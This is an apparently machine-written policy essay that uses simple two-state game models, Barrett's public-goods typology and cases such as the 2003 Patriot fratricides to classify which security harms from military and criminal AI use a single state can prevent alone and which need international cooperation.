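# Which security harms from AI need international cooperation, and which one state can prevent alone

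## Security harms from AI and the ways states can respond

Armed forces, intelligence services and criminals use artificial intelligence (AI), and the resulting harm often crosses borders. A state can prevent some of this harm alone, but for the rest it needs other states to act too. Governments have limited time and goodwill for negotiation, so it matters which harms require cooperation.

A navy that buys software to pick out enemy vessels in radar and camera images can test it without any other government's agreement. Before connecting the software to a weapon, the navy can run it on recordings of ferries and fishing boats, try it in fog, and reject it if it fails. The navy benefits from these tests whatever other navies do, because software that picks the wrong targets wastes missiles and kills bystanders.

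Suppose a rival navy's software misidentifies another navy's patrol as an attack. The patrolling navy cannot test the software, see its training data or switch it off. It might reduce the danger by keeping its ships farther away or arming them better, but only the rival can correct the error. A state can prevent a harm by itself if a safeguard benefits it enough to be worth adopting and removes most of the harm it faces. Otherwise, it needs other states to cooperate.

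### What AI does in military and security work today

AI is a family of technologies that includes language models, programs that interpret images and programs that make predictions from data. Military AI is the use of any of these by armed forces or defence ministries, in weapons or for other purposes. What counts as "military" is less clear. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, that some states also use their soldiers for policing, border control and disaster relief, while others use them only to fight wars. They do not see this variety as an obstacle to international talks, and they are probably right, but it complicates a binding rule. A limit on "military" surveillance drones, for example, would cover border patrols in a country where soldiers guard the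 border, but not the same drones used by police in a neighbouring country.

Much military AI does routine work, such as predicting when an engine will need repair, routing supply convoys and training recruits. The uses that matter most for security harms are intelligence analysis, decision support, targeting, autonomous weapons and cyber operations.

Intelligence analysis means sifting satellite images, intercepted messages and other records for patterns. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, found that a religious affairs intelligence operation in China had shrunk from many teams of analysts to one office, where an AI assistant produces thousands of investigations a month, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

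Decision-support software helps commanders plan by proposing courses of action within limits that people set, such as an area, a deadline or a tolerance for civilian damage. The US military uses the Maven Smart System for this, and the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026, as Terrill reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). The military's AI chief said in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Using one system is convenient, but a single fault can now affect many users.

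US forces also use Maven for targeting, which means choosing what to strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited it with helping them hit 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That figure measures speed, not how many of the targets were the right ones. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that introducing Maven's AI targeting had reduced harm or improved accuracy.

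An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian investigators believe that a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was one, because it had no antenna linking it to an operator and carried a small computer that could pick the final target. This evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, though reporters saw such computers in the wreckage of two other drones. These weapons do not yet fill the battlefield, as McAuliffe notes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), but both armies already use drones that recognise targets and steer themselves towards them.

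AI now does much of the work of breaking into computer networks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that automated most stages of its operations and targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. People still chose the targets in the operations Anthropic studied.

### Accident, misuse and structural risk

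Researchers usually sort AI risks by how the harm comes about. For some time they used two categories, accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for a third, structural risks.

In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misjudges what is in front of it. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, such as a fraudster faking someone's voice. Structural risk can arise without a malfunction or misuse, when AI changes the situation in which people make decisions so that even competent and well-meaning people feel pressure to make dangerous choices.

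Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack partly through its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If AI becomes good enough at finding submarines and missile launchers in sensor data, a state may fear that a first strike would disarm it. In a crisis, it would then have a reason to escalate early, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might be fought without AI. Writing in 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario was.

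They classify a harm by what would have to change to prevent it. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, while preventing an accident means making an engineer more patient, cautious or competent. A risk is structural if changing one agent's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

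Competition can also affect how a machine is designed, which gives some apparent accidents a structural cause. After a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars.

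Labelling a risk as an accident, misuse or structural does not show whether one state can address it alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe lean slightly towards leaving accidents and misuse to each government and structural risks to diplomats. They think it appropriate for single companies or countries to deal with a risk such as accidental bias in algorithms, and they write that many other significant risks "cannot be addressed through unilateral action". That may well be true of many risks, whichever label they carry.

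As with accidents, one state can prevent some kinds of AI misuse alone but not others. A government can secure its own ministries' networks against criminals who use AI tools. But it cannot withdraw an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, once a company abroad has published it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that national regulation may fail to control AI's risks even inside the country that adopts it, because people can use AI products, and cause harm with them, across borders.

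Structural risks are not always international. The pressure on Uber's engineers came from their careers and their market, and a single country's legislature, agencies and courts can change both. In the nuclear example, a state that worries about its missiles can hide them better without other states' agreement. If it builds more missiles instead, its rival may see a new threat, and the two states then share a problem.

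A harm can be structural from an engineer's point of view and still be well within one government's power to prevent. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of accidents and misuse, the agent is an engineer or a malicious individual, and a state makes the rules for such people. A defender of the three categories could reply that structural risk needs cooperation by definition, because no single agent can remove it, but that follows only if "agent" includes states.

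The categories also overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay, warns that the boundaries between them become vague if "structural" means only that structural causes are especially important. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, keep all three types and add a distinction between harms that come all at once and harms that build up over time. That distinction helps a government decide when to act, but not whether it can act alone.

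States can act alone against some harms from military AI, even when the technology crosses borders. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of a global commission that the Dutch government launched, argues that military AI demands coordinated governance because people develop and deploy it across borders. But that does not mean every harm needs joint action. In a foreword to the report, two Dutch ministers warn of systems whose training data do not match the situation on the ground. An army can look for that mismatch in its own systems, wherever the software came from.

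### The harms in question

Six harms need sorting:

- A state's own military AI can fail, for instance by marking civilians as fighters, and kill people whom nobody meant to attack.
- AI in nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces) can give leaders a false alarm or leave them too little time to doubt it.
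- When the AI systems of two rivals meet in a crisis, each may react to the other faster than people can step in, and a small clash can grow into a large one.
- States may field autonomous weapons before they have tested them properly, because each fears that the other will have them first.
- States and companies may cut corners on safety in a race to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.
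- Criminals and terrorists may use AI to carry out attacks, on computer networks or with biological and chemical weapons, for which they used to lack the skill.

### From acting alone to binding agreements

Responses to security harms from AI range from those a state can carry out alone to those that need extensive cooperation from other states. Cooperation takes time and concessions, so a government has good reason to choose the effective response that requires the least cooperation.

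A state can adopt domestic safeguards without other states' cooperation. Its navy, for example, can test its software, train its crews, have lawyers review the system and require an officer's approval before launching a missile. These safeguards are still difficult to maintain. A system that passes its tests in a desert may do badly in snow, as Persi Paoli and colleagues caution, so it needs new tests for each new setting. Governments may also become less willing to require safeguards. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect national standards to weaken when states race one another, and Ho and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness.

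A state can also defend itself without other states' consent. It can fit its ships with decoys and better armour, and its ministries can patch their networks. These measures limit the damage that someone else's AI can do, but they don't change the AI itself.

Restraint means giving up a capability or a use of it. It is unilateral if, for example, the navy's government declares that its software will never fire on a ship without an officer's order, and keeps to this whatever its rivals do. Reciprocal restraint continues only if the other side follows, with or without a written agreement. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, described something close to this in a remark that Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote. He thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the speed of their machines put it at a disadvantage. Reciprocal restraint depends on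 each side knowing what the other is doing, but a government could easily mistake a rival's experiment for a weapon in service.

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that is not legally binding. If most navies came to expect that an officer approves every shot, a navy that removed the officer might lose standing and perhaps partners, though no court could enforce the norm. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces, such as a hotline between two naval headquarters or notice before an exercise with uncrewed boats. Such measures may be the easiest way to keep a patrol from being mistaken for an attack, since officers who know that a patrol is coming have less reason to believe a machine that reports an attack. Persi Paoli and colleagues want states to use a United Nations process to develop such measures and agree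 on core principles, which could later grow into voluntary norms.

An agreement is an exchange of promises between states, and it is binding when international law obliges them to keep it. Verification means collecting and judging evidence of whether a state keeps its commitment. Even the loosest common rules are difficult to set up. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think states would need a sufficiently shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor those lines, and political means to punish whoever crosses them.

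Historical precedents for binding limits are only modestly encouraging. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. They see strong precedent for only one multilateral approach, which is to stop a technology from spreading to more states and attach norms to its use. They also consider going beyond verified limits to an international monopoly, in which a single organisation controls the most advanced AI. This would require less intrusive monitoring, but states might have to give up some sovereignty. They conclude that it is too soon to know which of these arrangements is feasible.

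Coercion falls outside this scale because it aims to change what another state does without that state's consent. A government can threaten, impose sanctions, sabotage a programme or refuse to sell. These actions are unilateral towards the target, even when allies take them together. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have all used export controls to keep certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as Ho and colleagues note. Refusing to sell does not always stop a rival from getting a technology. The Zaporizhzhia drone contained a small computer that Nvidia, the American chip company, does not sell in Russia, but buyers can find it on resale markets, as Ruberry reported in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

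## How to tell whether a harm depends on other states

A state can act alone if a safeguard is worth its cost and removes most of the harm. A model with two states makes both conditions precise. The numbers below are only illustrations, and real governments face more than one rival and have more than one option, but the arithmetic shows what a government would have to estimate.

### A model with two states

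Call the states A and B, and consider one safeguard that each of them can adopt or leave. An expected loss is the damage from an event multiplied by its probability. An accident that would cost A 500 and has a 2% chance of happening in a year, for example, gives an expected loss of 10. The model needs three numbers:

- α is A's expected loss from lacking the safeguard itself.
- β is A's expected loss from B's lacking it.
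- c is what the safeguard costs A, counting money, delay and any military advantage it gives up.

A's total loss is the sum of whichever of these apply. For the moment, B has the same numbers.

If A adopts the safeguard, it avoids α and gives up c. B's choice doesn't affect this comparison, because nothing A does changes β. So A has reason to act alone if α exceeds c (the incentive test). But A still faces β if B doesn't adopt the safeguard too, so acting alone is enough only if β is small relative to α + β (the sufficiency test). If the harm is nuclear war, even a small share may be too much.

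A's safeguard also prevents a loss of β to B, which A has no selfish reason to count. (Some measures instead make the other state less safe, which political scientists call the security dilemma.) If c lies between α and α + β, neither state adopts the safeguard alone, but both gain if both adopt it, because each then bears c and avoids losses of α + β. If c exceeds α + β, an agreement on that safeguard is not worth making, and the governments should look for one with a lower c.

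Suppose the safeguard is testing a navy's target-recognition software, with α = 10, β = 2 and c = 3. Untested software mostly endangers the navy that uses it. If neither state tests, A loses 12. If A tests its own software, it loses 3 to the testing and 2 to B's untested software, for a total of 5. The tests remove 10 of the 12 points of harm, or 83%. A treaty that made B test too would reduce A's losses by at most another 2, so A doesn't need one.

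Now suppose the safeguard is a second sensor check before a ship fires on an approaching patrol, with α = 4, β = 8 and c = 3. Here β is larger than α because a navy that fires by mistake has to deal with an angry neighbour, while the navy fired on may lose a ship and its crew. The check is worth adopting, but it only reduces A's total loss from 12 to 11, and two-thirds of the harm remains.

A depends on B's conduct here but may not need B to promise anything. If B faces the same costs and losses as A, it gains by adopting the check, and may only need to learn that the check works. If B adopts it, A's loss falls to 3. But if B's ships are older and the check costs B 5, B refuses, because it would spend 5 to save 4. A could offer to pay part of the bill. Any contribution above 1 leaves B better off, and any below 8 leaves A better off.

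Finally, suppose the safeguard is an extra year of trials for a new class of uncrewed boats, with α = 4, β = 4 and c = 6. These are the losses:

| | B runs the trials | B skips the trials |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs the trials** | A loses 6, B loses 6 | A loses 10, B loses 4 |
| **A skips the trials** | A loses 4, B loses 10 | A loses 8, B loses 8 |

If B runs the trials, A loses 4 by skipping them and 6 by running them. If B skips them, A loses 8 by skipping and 10 by running. Either way, A loses 2 less by skipping, and so does B. Both therefore skip the trials and lose 8 each, when they would have lost 6 each if both had run them.

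This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Between states, it produces a mutual-restraint problem, in which each side prefers that both hold back but neither gains by holding back alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same pressure on institutions that favour stronger safeguards but fear losing an advantage to others that move faster.

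Talking doesn't remove the temptation, since each state would still save 2 by breaking its word. Barrett (1999), an economist who studies international cooperation, notes that if states play the game only once, the lack of a central authority is "fatal to the collective good". But governments usually deal with each other for decades, so the threat of retaliation can keep them honest. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that this will always work for AI, because one violation might give the violator so much power that nobody could retaliate.

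The bargain over trials also gains each side only 2, so they should not make it if they would lose more than that by negotiating it and monitoring each other. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists drawbacks of coordination, including less national sovereignty, less room to experiment with rules, and long negotiations between countries with different goals.

### When losses do not simply add up

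The model adds α and β, as if each missing safeguard did its own separate damage. Often the damage depends on the combination.

Suppose states A and B each hold a copy of the same AI model, which can plan and carry out cyberattacks. Thieves who steal either copy can duplicate it as often as they like, so both states lose 8 if either fails to guard its copy. Guarding costs 3. If both guard, each loses 3, and if neither does, each loses 8. If only A guards, it loses 11, the 3 it spent plus the 8 it failed to prevent. Guarding is therefore worthwhile for A only if B guards too.

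Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only if both stay at their posts, while either can catch a hare alone. Neither hunter wants to leave if he is sure the other will stay. Similarly, a state in this position needs assurance that the other side will keep the deal, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would need a threat of punishment to keep its own side.

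If A thinks there is a probability p that B will guard its copy, A's expected cost is 3 + 8(1 − p) if it guards and 8 if it doesn't. Guarding is therefore better for A only if p is above 37.5%. If guarding cost 6 instead of 3, p would have to be above 75%.

The stolen model is also a weakest-link problem, where everyone's protection depends on the state that does least. Such problems get harder as more states are involved. Suppose 20 other states hold copies, and each is 95% likely to guard its own, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them do is 0.95^20, or about 36%. This is just below the 37.5% that A needs, so A has no reason to guard its copy even though each other state is very likely to guard its own.

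In other cases, called best-effort problems, one capable state or group can protect everyone. Suppose a flaw in a widely used program would cost each state 8, and finding a repair costs 3. Either state can publish a repair that both can install, so finding one is worthwhile for A only if B does not. The danger is that each waits for the other.

A government should therefore apply the incentive test twice, first assuming that the other state has the safeguard and then assuming that it doesn't. If adopting the safeguard is worthwhile in both cases, the government should adopt it without waiting. If it is worthwhile in neither case, but both states would gain by adopting it together, they have a mutual-restraint problem. If it is worthwhile only when the other state has it too, each state needs assurance that the other will adopt it. If it is worthwhile only when the other state lacks it, they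 need to agree on which of them will adopt it.

### Barrett's five kinds of global public good

Economists call something a public good if its supplier can't keep anyone from benefiting and one person's use leaves no less for others. A global public good has both properties across countries. In the book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorted global public goods into five kinds, mainly by how countries' efforts combine. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduced his scheme and applied it to AI.

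| Kind | What supply depends on | Examples | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or group | Deflecting an asteroid, stopping an outbreak at its source | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest country's effort | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | Usually |
| Aggregate effort | All countries' efforts added together | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes |
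| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using or testing nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time or building oil tankers | No, once enough countries take part |

Barrett argues in *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, published in Resources, that a single country would pay to deflect an asteroid that was going to destroy humanity, because its own stake is large enough. Eradicating smallpox required every country to take part. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the disease would still exist if health workers had not isolated that patient and vaccinated his contacts. But each country gained by joining in as long as all the others did, which makes eradication a stag hunt. Climate change is harder to solve because a country can gain by leaving others to cut their emissions.

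Barrett expects some cooperation to be useful for all five kinds. Even with an asteroid, countries may need to agree on what to do and who pays. Anomaly's (2009) review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, adds that leaders who could afford a single best effort would still rather have another capable country pay for it. So a state may not act even when it can do so alone.

AI Impacts considers a future in which governments lead the development of AI far more capable than people. The group classes the technical work of making such AI safe as a single best effort, because one country could solve the problem for everyone. This holds only "in isolation", because governments racing one another may put speed ahead of safety work they would otherwise have done. Preventing a government from keeping the benefits for itself requires mutual restraint.

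Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, place different parts of AI safety under three of the kinds of public good. They think a breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program behaves as specified, could be a single best effort. Basic monitoring is a weakest link, since unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone. Developing common standards for safety assessments is an aggregate effort and needs broad participation to keep developers from moving to places with lighter rules.

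Some of these tasks belong to more than one kind. A proof method discovered in one country is of little use until developers elsewhere adopt it, so finding it may be a best-effort problem, while getting everyone to use it may be a weakest-link problem. Safety standards also involve more than one kind of task. Agreeing on how to test a model is mostly coordination, much like agreeing on how to measure time. But running an expensive test and then holding back a model that fails it is costly, so a state may be tempted to let others do it. A government that treats "safety standards" as a single item will therefore overestimate or underestimate how hard it is to get states to cooperate.

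Anomaly's main criticism is that Barrett stretches the idea of a public good too far. Barrett treats the protection of human rights as a global public good because people everywhere suffer when they learn of abuses. Anomaly replies that, by that reasoning, hiding a massacre would do as much good as preventing it. He wants to distinguish outcomes that everyone recognises as beneficial from outcomes that some moral theory recommends. The distinction matters for military AI because a limit on a weapon is a public good for two rivals only if both would rather live with the limit than without it, and a government that expects to win an arms race may prefer to have no limit.

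### The four factors of Dennis and colleagues

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) identifies four factors that give states a reason to govern AI internationally.

Cross-border externalities (β in the two-state model) are harms that fall on people outside the country where the AI was built or used. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that such harms are a regular result of AI supply chains, which spread development, data and customers across different countries.

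Regulatory arbitrage means that companies move to avoid strict rules. *AI regulation* models this as a game in three steps. First, a government decides whether to regulate conduct that it thinks harms its citizens. Companies then either adapt their products or try to escape the rule. Finally, the government accepts some evasion or extends its rules across borders. Arbitrage raises c, because the strict country loses business, and lowers α, because the harm may return from abroad. Arbitrage alone can therefore make a rule fail the incentive test.

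Some governments lack the staff or expertise to regulate AI. Such a government may want a safeguard but be unable to put it in place, so a promise from it would achieve little without help. United Nations University recommends aligning national laws with international technical standards, so that countries with few regulators don't have to design complicated systems of their own.

Interoperability is the ability of different countries' rules and technical systems to work together. Incompatible standards can split markets and weaken safety measures. This is largely a coordination problem, and states may solve it without much pressure because taking the lead could serve their own interests. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) finds that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate these efforts, but expects that countries good at getting others to recognise common frameworks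 could gain influence over global AI governance.

Dennis and colleagues applied the factors to nine policy areas and found strong benefits from international governance in five:

- oversight of companies that provide computing power
- content provenance, meaning ways to trace where an image or text came from
- evaluations of AI models
- monitoring of incidents
- protocols for managing risk

They found lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, training data provenance, chip distribution, and bias reduction. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the study, advises leaving these four areas to national governments or lighter forms of international governance.

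Chips are a surprising entry on the lower list, given how much governments argue about them. This may be because the few states that control the supply chain can already restrict sales without a global agreement, and would lose influence by sharing that control.

The ranking is a useful guide to civilian AI policy, but it doesn't settle which security harms need cooperation. None of its nine areas is a military use of AI, and its factors also measure the benefits of acting together, which can be large even where each state could protect itself. For example, two countries might want compatible evaluations so that companies don't have to take the same test twice. For security harms, externalities and arbitrage matter most because they determine whether a state's own safeguard works.

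### Who enforces a rule, and at what stage

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort the possible arrangements for governing AI by who enforces them and by whether they intervene in a technology's development, spread or use. This gives nine combinations.

| Stage | Companies and professional bodies | States | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | Research guidelines, with exclusion for those who break them | Caps on the technology, which states enforce and verify | An agency that monitors development and can enforce compliance |
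| **Proliferation** | Norms about what to publish | Export controls and agreements not to spread the technology | One organisation with exclusive control |
| **Deployment** | Best practice | Licences and national standards | International rules, which may enter domestic law automatically |

Intervening early leaves more chances to catch a problem later. It may also mean watching fewer actors, because training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. But states object more to early limits, because a limit on development can deprive them of a technology before they have had the chance to use it.

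The stage also affects how much one state depends on another. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that if France protects its citizens' privacy and America does not, "so much the worse for America". Each country bears most of the harm from its own lax rules on use, so β is small. They think it is dangerous to be as relaxed about other countries' rules on development and proliferation, especially of military technology, because what one country builds or lets spread can threaten all the others.

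Who should enforce a rule depends on the incentives. In a coordination problem, people's interests mostly agree, and they need a shared expectation. Professional norms or a state that moves first can provide one. The United States, for instance, influences aviation safety abroad by keeping out airlines that don't meet its standards. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone can gain by breaking the norm, so Emery-Xu and colleagues want explicit rewards and penalties, applied by strong states or international bodies.

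Other researchers make the same distinction. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) contrasts building common AI platforms, where individual and collective interests mostly align, with AI races, where they diverge. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), lecture slides on a later paper by Barrett, summarises his view that states find it relatively easy to coordinate but struggle to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce agreements. A government that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a coordination problem will publish principles that other states don't follow, while one that makes the opposite mistake will waste years on unnecessary inspections.

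Emery-Xu and colleagues expect AI to produce more competition than coordination. The same methods underlie most modern AI, so a commercial advance can quickly become a military one, and economic growth also adds to a state's power. They don't expect professional norms to survive serious rivalry either. They recall that workers in Vienna marched for peace on May Day 1914, and many of them marched for war three months later. This is only one case, but engineers who object to a weapon in peacetime could well change their minds once their country is under threat.

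### Guessed numbers, relative power and changing technology

States have to estimate α, β and c, but for many decisions rough estimates are enough. For the software tests, α is 10 and c is 3, so A's estimate of α could be three times too high and testing would still be worthwhile. A smaller error would change the result for the uncrewed boats. If the true α were a little over one and a half times the estimate of 4, each navy would run the trials without any agreement. An army can make its estimates for common failures more precise by counting those failures in exercises. It has no such record for a harm that has never happened, such as a nuclear war that starts with an AI error, so the objection that the model rests on guesses is much stronger there.

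Governments also make bad guesses about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that President Truman insisted the Soviet Union would "never" develop an atomic bomb, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer argued that it soon would. A government that relies on such a guess may refuse a bargain it will later want.

Uncertainty can change the kind of problem that states face. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* considers a climate threshold beyond which catastrophe follows. If a large emitter knows where the threshold lies and trusts enough others to cut emissions, it has a reason to cut its own, because its cuts can prevent the catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg showed that if countries don't know where the threshold lies, the problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Their experiments suggest that people are then unlikely to cooperate, probably because no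 country can tell whether its own effort will make the difference. States may face the same difficulty with AI if they cannot tell how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous.

The model also leaves out power relative to a rival, which governments care about a great deal. Suppose A instead tries to minimise a score equal to its own loss plus the gap between its loss and B's. The software tests are still worthwhile, because they help A far more than they help B. But A no longer gains by adopting the second check before firing. If A adopts it alone, A's loss falls from 12 to 11 and B's falls from 12 to 4, so A's score worsens from 12 to 18. If both states adopt the check, each scores 3, but A could then lower its score to −3 by dropping the check, so it is tempted to cheat. The check is now a mutual-restraint problem, although each state would have adopted it alone if it cared only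 about its own loss.

Concern for relative power makes existing mutual-restraint problems worse too. An equal deal on the uncrewed boats still leaves each state 2 better off, because it doesn't change the gap between them. But the reward for cheating rises from 2 to 8.

Governments sometimes act as if they count the gap. Blomquist and colleagues warn that major AI powers may refuse to share safety advances that they think also give a strategic advantage, and that some safety research does make AI more capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that a state unsure of winning a race has reason to favour limits on it, but loses interest in them as it grows more confident. They also think powerful states accept rules against spreading a technology more readily than limits on their own technology, because such rules preserve their lead. The objection is therefore right, and the remedy is to count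 lost advantage among a safeguard's drawbacks. Doing so will hardly change the result between close allies but can reverse it between rivals.

Technology can also move a harm from one kind to another. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a given image-recognition model about every six months. At that pace, if the price of computing stayed the same, a training run that costs 100 million dollars today would cost about 100,000 dollars in five years. Other kinds of AI may improve faster or slower. But if training a dangerous model becomes that cheap, a problem of mutual restraint among a few rich states becomes a weakest-link problem among nearly all states.

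The change can also make agreement easier. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, another warhead was worth little to either, and they could agree to limit the number. By contrast, a 1972 treaty restricted missile defence while it didn't work well, but the United States withdrew when the technology began to look viable. Political change can also make cooperation harder. Barrett doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox today, because Somalia's government, which helped to stop the last outbreak, fell in 1991. A government should therefore reclassify a harm whenever one of the numbers used to classify it changes.

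States can also change the payoffs deliberately. *Earth stewardship* describes how the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, threatened trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. A penalty of 3 would work the same way for the uncrewed boats. If B has joined an agreement to run the trials, A gains 2 by skipping them but loses 3 to the penalty, so it joins too. If B has not joined, nobody imposes the penalty and A stays out. The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each navy needs only assurance that the other will join. As Anomaly points out, the Montreal Protocol had an easier task because industry had cheap and effective substitutes for the banned chemicals. A navy that believes uncrewed boats will decide its next war expects to lose much more from delay, and a penalty smaller than its expected gain from staying out won't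 change its mind.

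## Failures of a state's own military AI

If an army's targeting software fails, the army may kill its own soldiers or lose public support. It can test, restrict or withdraw the software without other states' cooperation. In the two-state model, α is usually large and β small for these failures, so they are the clearest case for acting alone.

The US military uses the term "unintended engagement" for a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted, listed jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations among the possible causes.

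### How military AI fails

An AI system learns patterns from examples and can fail where those patterns no longer hold. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Training on more landscapes does not always solve the problem. If engineers test such a model only in temperate Europe and keep adjusting it until it passes, it may get worse at recognising targets in the tropics, even though it was trained on tropical landscapes too. This may go unnoticed until a war, because people cannot fully trace how the model reaches its decisions.

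An enemy will look for conditions in which a military AI system fails and try to create them, for example by building decoys, jamming a drone's radio link or sending false signals. Peacetime tests measure performance only against the tricks the testers thought of, so they probably understate how often the system will fail in combat.

Requiring a person to approve each shot helps only if that person would notice a mistake. Operators who have seen a system work hundreds of times may stop checking it, especially when they have only seconds to decide.

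It can also be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search for individual tanks and hit an unlawful target, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is to blame. This affects prevention as well as punishment, because a commander who expects to be held responsible for a drone's mistakes has more reason to limit where it can search.

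### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces both accidents partly to faults in the automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones. An error in an automated decision aid started each chain of failures, and the units' habit of relying on the automated settings let it continue.

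The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that several weaknesses had combined. The Patriot software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were broad because they covered such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and had been trained mainly to recognise threats, not to spot false alarms.

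The accident did not depend on enemy deception. The US Army could have narrowed the Patriot's criteria and trained its crews differently without any agreement with Iraq. Britain could do less, because it could check its own transponders but not rewrite the Patriot's software. A state that suffers such an accident may therefore not control the remedy, even when the system belongs to a close ally.

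The Patriot missile system used in 2003 followed rules that engineers had written, whereas many newer systems learn from data. Its accidents that year are therefore better evidence of how crews treat automated systems than of how modern AI models fail.

### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Most experiments on automation bias have used small American samples and civilian tasks, so Horowitz and Kahn ran a larger one on a military task. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

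Each person had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, each showing a partly or fully obscured aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The other rounds had no advice and served as a control. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained.

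People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with their background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and used it to estimate the probability of a change, with other characteristics held at their averages. The probability was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people in between, and fell to 16% for those with the most. As familiarity alone increased, the probability rose from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

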